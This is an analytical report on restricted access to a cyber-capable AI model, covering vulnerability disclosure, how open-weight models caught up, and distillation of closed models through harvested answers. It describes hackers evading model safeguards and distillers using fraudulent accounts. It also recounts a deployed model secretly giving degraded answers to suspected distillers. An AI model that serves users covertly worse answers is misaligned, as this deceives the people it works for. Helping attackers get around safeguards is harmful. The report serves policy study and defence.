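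Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It planned to use the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. Owners of widely used software would find and fix their own flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers had a tool as good. Much of the value therefore had to come from $B$ in the formula above, the benefit of defences built during the delay.

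After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and write and publish a repair (a patch), and then every user has to install it. Until a user does so, an attacker can still use the flaw on that user's machine.

Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), it released a public version called Claude Fable 5, which passed cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A government order then took Fable 5 and Mythos off the market temporarily.

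### Was Mythos Preview really ahead?

The delay could help only if attackers had no other tool as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding flaws from writing exploits, because Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in writing exploits.

Epoch AI merged about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons put the two models level, partly because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2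 on ExploitBench, a newer and harder test, well above GPT-5.5 and more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations had also begun to spend far more on finding flaws, with Anthropic paying part of the bill, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The security expert Schneier denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better at this than other models.

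AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw someone has already located is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this does not show that a small model could have found the flaws itself. Stronger evidence comes from the security company Forescout, which tested 50 models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, two models that anyone could already use, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, could find and exploit flaws without elaborate instructions. Forescout also used AI to help find four previously unknown flaws in a widely used program, one of them in code its analysts had already checked by hand. It conceded that these models might not match Mythos for scale, speed or quality.

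The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data that is among the most heavily audited programs, got little from Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counts one of these as a genuine bug with no effect on security. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools he had used before. But the maintainers had already used those tools to remove the easier flaws from curl, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on code that nobody has searched as thoroughly.

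Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements matter a good deal because people have to check the reports. If the conclusion is right, Anthropic mainly withheld from the public the ability to write exploits. Attackers need this ability more than defenders do, since a defender can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. The restriction was therefore better targeted than one would think from the talk of "thousands" of newly found flaws.

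Tests of GLM-5.2 in the summer showed the same pattern. The security company Semgrep asked models to detect one common kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and the best Claude model 37 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. But in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Semgrep's co-founder said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

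### What the partners did with the time

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, measured how many more flaws the partners disclosed. He followed 13 firms, the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, and compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join. If disclosures were rising everywhere for some general reason, the Chinese firms should show the rise too, and the extra growth at the partner firms would be the effect of access. Mosk estimates

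$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ covers whatever affected all firms in that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $G_{it}$ is 1 for a partner firm from the month it got access and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.784, and since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120 per cent. The average partner had disclosed 29 flaws a month, so the rise comes to roughly 36 more per firm.

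| Comparison, from Mosk | Period | Extra disclosures at partner firms |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 120% |
| 27 larger Chinese firms only | the same | about 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | about 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, pretending that the launch was in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | none |

The 26 non-Chinese firms, which include banks, chip makers and security companies, resemble the partners more closely than the 267 Chinese firms do. Most of the Chinese firms are tiny by comparison, and on average they disclosed fewer than one flaw a month. But Mosk had to end the comparison with the 26 in May because some of them may have joined in June. That left only two months after the launch, which also makes the result less certain statistically. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms, measured from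 February, was only about 27 per cent in the first month of access and 68 per cent in the second, and it grew later. Much of the difference between 120 and 40 per cent may therefore come from the different periods covered, and a longer comparison with the 26 might well have given a larger figure.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic chose firms with a great deal of widely used code and large security teams. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for their usual number of disclosures but not for their greater ability to use a new tool, so an ordinary software company might gain less from the same access. The test with a false launch date makes it unlikely that the gap between the partners and the comparison firms was already widening, but it cannot rule out another cause that began in April, such as the sudden increase in spending that Epoch AI points to. The Chinese firms also lacked the other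 American models that came out that summer, and the later months of the comparison probably partly reflect that disadvantage.

The number of published flaws found by the partners' own teams rose from about 4 per firm a month to 32, which is the best evidence that access helped. But their finds make up only a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a more generous count. Most of the rest came from outsiders, whose reports to the partner firms roughly tripled even though independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview.

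The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times, and Mosk finds no sign that the firms were just publishing a backlog. Researchers who had previously searched the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms outside the programme, although the numbers for each researcher are small.

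Mosk has not yet found a fall in attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of these, or 1.9 per cent, within three months of disclosure. If disclosures rise by two thirds to about 570 and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to 1.1 per cent even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk found a similar pattern: compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the share fell but the number did not change significantly. Because the numbers are small, he can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had also already prepared many of the attacks seen between April and September, so any benefit should appear later.

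### Finding is faster than fixing

The partners kept up with the flaws they made public. Mosk looked at reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. The partners took no longer to repair these flaws than they had before the launch. Four organisations that distribute versions of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most servers, typically passed on repairs to the partners' flaws within a day, also as before.

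But a company usually publishes a flaw only when it has a patch, so these measures leave out flaws that are still unpatched. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mosk's 36 extra disclosures a month per firm add up to about 470 for all 13 firms. Even allowing for disclosures by the other organisations in the programme, most of the flaws must have been unpublished, and many unrepaired.

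Open-source projects had more trouble, since a few volunteers may maintain code that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand of these projects, found 23,019 possible flaws, and estimated that 6,202 were serious. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic had passed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had patched 97. That is 6 per cent of the flaws reported and 0.4 per cent of those found. Maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws that Anthropic considered serious, or 14 per cent, according to a news report on longform.social. The same report says that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

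The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, dates the count of 97 to 22 May, six and a half weeks after the launch. Researchers who report a flaw often allow 90 days for a repair, so a low figure was to be expected that early. The early claims were also hard for outsiders to check. VulnCheck searched the public record and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one credited to Glasswing by name. Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The company has a fair reason to keep quiet about unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but its silence meant nobody else could judge its results in the months when they mattered most.

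By June, Anthropic itself was calling repair the bottleneck and had begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Comcast, a telecommunications company in the programme, reached the same view. Its contributor to OODA Loop's *How Frontier AI Is Changing the Economics of Cybersecurity* argues that the important question is whether an organisation can promptly check, rank and repair the flaws the models find.

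OpenAI tried to ease the bottleneck by supplying patches along with the reports. Its programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for ordinary defensive work and a Red tier for teams that test systems by attacking them with permission. In November 2026 OpenAI offered some Red customers a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, and announced that it had used the model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The work cost $1.2 million and covered 948 issues, about $1,270 each. The Vanguard USA cites two differing accounts of these issues. CyberScoop describes them as flaws for which the model wrote exploits, all since patched, while TechCrunch describes them as potential issues for which OpenAI prepared patches. OpenAI also counted at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser.

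Either way, $1.2 million is very little for a search of such important code, and maintainers can deal with a report much faster if it comes with a good patch. They still have to review the patch, and until users install it, attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. Anthropic's security team found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours, for about $2,000 each. Once attackers have a comparable model, users who take weeks to install a patch will be in more danger than they were before anyone found the flaw.

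### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview lost its lead over other closed models before open-weight models caught up. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed it on ExploitBench, although OpenAI reserved its strongest cybersecurity functions for Daybreak members. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the first open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level was GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published about five months after Anthropic's announcement. That judgement may be a little early, because Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, which would place it closer to those of February or March.

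Epoch AI has since shown that GLM-5.3 can exploit flaws as well as detect them. Its researchers used the model to build a working Firefox exploit that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a prepared website. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to bring victims to the site, and that an exploit is only one of several steps. Still, Semgrep's co-founder had found a few months earlier that open-weight models lacked the ability to build working exploits.

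Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested in November how well models could break into two simulated company networks. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved users can get, reached 81 per cent of the goals, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download reached 73 per cent. In the harder network, where the models had to get through one company's systems to reach another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's reached 21.

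Those last figures are 87 and 68 per cent. If the overall scores are simple averages of the two networks, DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on the easier one, at about 78 per cent to 75. The restricted model would then have led only on the long attack, by a clear margin. This agrees with AISI's finding that open-weight models trail by more in long attacks than in short tasks.

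An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's. An attacker who can afford many attempts may care more about the difference in price than the difference in success rates, at least where a failed attempt does not alert the victim.

The Vals results suggest that restricting access to a model of GPT-6 Sol's level now keeps much less from attackers than it would have in the spring. They do not show that open-weight models have caught up with the most capable restricted ones. The tests covered only two simulated networks, and breaking into those is a different task from finding new flaws in well-tested software. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak was also no longer OpenAI's best model, since the company announced GPT-6 Cyber in the same week.

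### "Black October"

So many serious flaws and attacks came to light in the second half of October 2026 that people in the security industry began to call it "Black October". The most important case was a pair of flaws that let attackers take control of websites running PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of sites. Researchers had suggested in 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work until AI helped. PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update on 20 October and released it the next day. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install it immediately or take their sites offline, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*.

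In the same weeks, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Researchers had apparently found many of them with Claude. GitLab, a platform for software developers, fixed a flaw of the highest severity. Reuters reported that a criminal had sent AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker whose AI tool had attacked hundreds of organisations.

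These events have less in common than the label suggests. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that disclosing a flaw does not mean anyone has used it. One incident on the popular lists was a break-in at a software company that lasted from April to July. Many of the other items were repairs, which one would expect to rise sharply if giving defenders strong models was working.

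The PHP case shows how defenders can lose a head start while flaws are still being patched. Two groups of defenders found the flaws first and told the maintainers privately. *Black October*, by Sundararajan, describes how details leaked before the patch was ready. OpenAI publicised the discovery on the same day. Volunteers did much of the patching, and the first patch did not cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, saw attempted attacks grow from thousands to millions, though it is unclear how many succeeded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process of making the fix slow and manual and said it would not cope with the number of flaws to come.

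Open-weight models seem to have played a small part in the publicly known cases. The two groups that found the PHP flaws used closed models from OpenAI and Google. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) also describes largely automated attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions by hackers who used models from Anthropic, Elon Musk's AI company and Moonshot. Moonshot's open-weight models are also available through an online service, so this case does not prove that the attacks depended on downloadable weights. The hackers got past some of the models' safeguards, including those of companies that keep their weights secret.

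That evidence is lopsided because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. Some of the millions of attempts on PHP sites may well have involved open-weight models, and no one would be able to tell.

On 30 October Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long defended open models, said he was nervous about but largely stood by a claim he had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little had changed. Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gives more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability. Some of those who gave the warnings have also changed their views.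 Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that it would be a disaster if criminals got the model, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50".

Lambert's original argument doesn't rule out the possibility that the delay prevented attacks, and neither do the October events. By the time Z.AI published GLM-5.3, defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for about five months. A quiet September could mean that the danger was never very great, or that defenders had already fixed the flaws attackers would otherwise have used. An open release in April would have let attackers search the same software before those repairs. Mosk's counts of attacks can't settle the question, because they are too small and cover only the first few months. A month is also a short time to look for harm, since break-ins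 can take much longer to discover and report.

### The defenders who were left out

Anthropic could not give Mythos Preview to all defenders without giving it to some attackers. The partners were mostly large American companies, and the launch left out independent researchers, most small software firms and whole countries. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. It also says that they distract from making systems harder to attack, and notes that the US government was proposing to cut $700 million from its cybersecurity agency. But it concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind.

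Some security researchers say the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vals results partly support this complaint. A defender who cannot get into a restricted tier, or whose legitimate requests a public model refuses, may now have less useful help than a criminal with a downloaded model. The defender can download the same model, and Vals's chief executive thinks the low prices will help companies test their own systems, but a small firm may not have the staff to set the model up.

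Anthropic agrees that many more defenders need access. In June it put the number at hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers, but said that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A request to find and test a flaw looks much the same whether the person owns the system or wants to break into it, so the company has relied on checking who its users are. On 6 October it opened three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, and all three include newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says that thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, and it has announced $1 billion of support for those who protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

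How much the early exclusions hurt defenders depends on what those defenders lacked. Some open-source maintainers had more reports than they could handle in May, and more people searching their code with Mythos Preview would have made that worse unless those people also sent patches. A small company with private code, by contrast, had to search it itself. It could use public models, which were already good at finding flaws if Epoch AI is right, but it would have had more false alarms and fewer people to check them.

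Lawfare compares the restricted release to a quarantine, which gives doctors time to make and distribute a vaccine but does not cure anyone. On that view, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been adding defenders from the first day, as fast as they could vet them. The case for this gets stronger each month, because open-weight models steadily reduce what restricted access keeps from attackers, while defenders without access still lack the better model.

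## Distillation: copying a closed model through its answers

Open-weight models may be catching up partly through distillation, which gives a rival some of a model's skill without the model's weights. The rival needs only the model's answers, which the developer has to sell. American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, and CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, points out that distillation gets around that protection.

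### How one model learns from another

The developer of the new model first writes questions, sometimes millions, about the skills it wants the model to have. It sends these to the stronger model, collects the answers and discards those it can tell are wrong. Then it trains its own model to give the same answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student.

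Suppose the teacher answers a question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. $L$ is large when the student finds the teacher's answer unlikely, and it falls towards zero as the student gets better at predicting it. After enough examples, the student also tends to answer new questions of the same kind as the teacher would.

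A company that distils its own model can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, for example 60 per cent to "large" and 30 per cent to "big". An outsider usually sees only the token the model chose, and so needs more answers to learn the same thing. Distillers most want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because that reasoning shows how to solve other problems. The answer alone teaches them little, since the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, may be a single number.

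In another form of distillation, the student attempts the question and the teacher grades the attempt. Alibaba's Qwen team tried both forms with its own models. The student scored 74.4 per cent on a set of AIME mathematics problems when it learned from its own graded attempts, and 55.0 per cent when it only copied answers. The better method took about a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a reward for success. Alibaba controlled both the teacher and the student, so an outsider would probably gain less.

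Distillation works best for skills that the questions cover and the student nearly has, such as writing code, using tools or setting out an argument. The student doesn't learn facts that no question brings up. A weak student may learn what a good answer looks like without learning to answer correctly, and no student can copy answers that the teacher's developer blocks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that safeguards are also unlikely to survive distillation. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, so a student model can't learn them from the teacher's answers. A distiller also has little reason to keep the teacher's refusals in its training data.

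### Anthropic's accusations

Developers of closed models routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object to rivals doing the same without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
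|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

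These are one company's statements about its own records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic is well placed to know how many exchanges took place and fairly well placed to know who was behind them. It is much less able to judge how much the rival models improved, because it did not see how their developers used the answers.

Other American developers made similar claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, and that Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic later sent a letter to a Senate committee accusing Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is more exchanges than it had alleged against the other three companies combined.

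### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable?

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted chips, which would be another reason for K3's strength.

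Moonshot had not responded when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* appeared. The Chinese government had earlier called such complaints from American companies groundless. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers were also unconvinced because of the lack of evidence, and that some of them noted K3's own technical innovations.

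The public evidence comes mostly from K3's answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 introduces itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed many of K3's answers and found that it introduced itself this way in a significant share of them. Moonshot therefore likely trained K3 on some text that Claude wrote. But that text could have come from an older Claude model or from the web, where people post a lot of Claude's writing, so the answers are weak evidence that Moonshot copied Fable in particular.

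The timing casts some doubt on the accusation. Anthropic released Fable to the public only about five weeks before K3 appeared, and had to suspend it for part of June. A pseudonymous commentator on X claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. If so, Fable's answers could have affected only the last stage of K3's training. That is possible, since MiniMax allegedly took only a day to switch to a new Claude model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, mentions one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it.

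### How closed developers protect their answers

The oldest defence, hiding the model's full reasoning, also makes it harder for honest users to see how the model reached a conclusion.

Anthropic has since required users to leave the earlier parts of a conversation unchanged, a restriction it calls preserved thinking. It warns that some customers may have to adjust their software, for example if the software shortens long conversations by rewriting earlier turns. Anthropic also limits the transfer of reasoning from its advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

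Other defences concern customers. Anthropic now checks student, start-up and security-researcher accounts more strictly and looks for coordinated use. A request for a careful analysis of some data is not suspicious on its own, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic lowers suspected distillers' usage limits, closes their accounts and charges them for some requests even when it blocks the answer.

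Regional bans differ by company. Anthropic's also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, while OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its rules. Google allows use in Hong Kong and Singapore on terms that forbid distillation. The Atlantic Council objects to controls based on named countries and companies, arguing that corporate structures change faster than the lists do.

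On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens they extract. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it said its detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use.

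A cut of that size in the data doesn't necessarily reduce what distillers gain by the same proportion. Suppose they used to collect 10 million answers and now get between 100,000 and 1 million. The lower figure is not far below the total Anthropic alleged for DeepSeek. If every tenfold increase in answers adds about the same amount of skill, a 99 per cent cut removes only the skill added by the last two increases. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects from its own models. It has asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers may otherwise move to a less protected service.

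The defences also hurt Anthropic, which says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company lost some trust over an earlier measure. In June it apologised for secretly giving worse answers from Fable when it suspected distillation, after researchers complained that this could spoil legitimate tests of the model. It now openly passes such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

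### The joint test of Kimi K3

If distillers can copy only what a closed model shows them, their models should be weakest in the areas where developers of closed models block the most answers. Hacking is one such area. British and American government testers examined K3's hacking skill in July 2026.

UK AISI and CAISI first used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. All the flaws date from after 2023. The model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into an exploit. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the benchmark grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes on the target (arbitrary code execution).

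The second test was the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The table combines the institutes' results with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
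| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The code execution result is firmer. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample, a model that fails on all of them probably has a true success rate below about 7 per cent, compared with nearly 50 per cent for the American models.

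K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, partly because its designers had built in a route.

### Did blocking the answers protect the skill?

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploits. K3 could then have learned programming and general knowledge from Claude without learning much about hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured a skill that ordinary customers, including distillers, could hardly access.

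The public version of Fable passes cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, so someone distilling Fable would at best have collected Opus 4.8's answers to them. K3's score of 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench is consistent with this, as it is slightly below the 38.1 per cent that CAISI had earlier measured for Opus 4.8.

But a model about as capable as Opus 4.8 would probably get a similar score without copying anything. K3 beat both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several general benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench in the same CAISI test. K3 scored only six to nine points below those two models. The 44-point gap is with the American models that are best at hacking. Public benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of open-weight models, so K3's general ability may be closer to that of Opus 4.8 than to that of the newest closed models. If so, its hacking score needs no special explanation.

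Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on hacking. Anthropic's February list of the skills Moonshot wanted does not include hacking, so Moonshot may not have asked for the answers that the filters would have blocked. The weakness goes back to well before Fable. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics.

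Moonshot could have weakened K3's hacking skill on purpose, for instance by leaving exploits out of its training data, but there is no public evidence that it did. A company worried about misuse would probably also have trained the model to refuse hacking requests, and K3 did not refuse them.

Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone. The test set-up can also shift a score by a few points. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 24.4 per cent here and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's earlier test. A shift of that size is far too small to explain a 44-point gap, but it matters for a six-point gap.

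GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released a few weeks later, is harder to reconcile with the idea that blocking worked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model tied with K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but in Z.AI's own tests it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming flaws, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8. A US government assessment rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far in cybersecurity and found that it could build complete exploits.

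Anthropic says that Z.AI distilled the hacking skills of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.AI did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment. According to Interconnects AI's *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI says it took the base model of GLM-5.2 and greatly extended its post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on selected answers and tasks. Both accounts could be true, because a developer would use a rival's answers during post-training.

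Z.AI either copied the skill despite the filters of Anthropic and its competitors, as Anthropic says, or developed it independently, in which case the filters made no difference. Either way, less than two months after K3's release, anyone could download a model that could do much of what K3 could not. The filters may still have slowed Z.AI down, but K3's low score is poor evidence that they did.

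### How much of the catch-up is due to distillation?

Kapoor counts it against these defences that the lag did not grow after closed developers introduced them, but it might have shrunk without them. Open-weight developers were improving their methods over the same period, and a steady lag is consistent with the defences having just offset those improvements or having done nothing. The trend alone is therefore weak evidence for either side, and Epoch AI's general estimates end in May 2026, before Anthropic's October measures.

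Comparing hacking with other skills doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity than for general ability, as we would expect if blocking answers worked, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported, so the claim needs better evidence than Anthropic's word. The number of exchanges is not enough evidence, because a few good answers may improve a model more than many poor ones.

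The best test would be a controlled experiment in which researchers train two copies of one base model with the same computing power and methods. One copy would get answers from a closed model, and the other would get an equal amount of material that its developers could have produced without that model. The difference between their scores on private tests would show what distillation adds. The accused companies have little reason to publish such a comparison, but Anthropic could run a version of it by training an older open-weight Kimi model on its records of the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot. To study hacking in particular, the researchers could add a third copy whose closed-model answers include those that the filters normally block.

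The October measures also offer a rough natural experiment. If they cut off most of the data, developers that relied heavily on Claude should now fall behind those that used it little. By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. One could measure how far each company's models trailed the best closed models before October and a year later, and see whether MiniMax's lag grew more. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and MiniMax may replace Claude's answers with those of another closed model. If it does so without falling behind, Anthropic's defences will have protected Claude but done little to slow the spread of its capabilities.

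## Encryption software: export controls of the 1990s

Encryption methods were already in print by the 1990s, so nobody had to extract them from a rival's product. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of 0s and 1s, can read it. The US government had adopted a public method, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Around the same time, academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Yet American companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad until 2000.

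US law treated encryption as a munition, even in office software. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a company needed the State Department's approval for each export, had to name the final customer, and could wait months for an answer. Software companies often sell through dealers and don't know who the final customer is. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and the software maker RSA Data Security on a faster procedure for products with keys of at most 40 bits. The export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers therefore used 40-bit keys.

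### What a short key means

If an encryption method is sound, an eavesdropper can do little better than try every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion}, \qquad 2^{56} = 2^{16} \times 2^{40} = 65{,}536 \times 2^{40} \approx 72{,}000 \text{ trillion}$$

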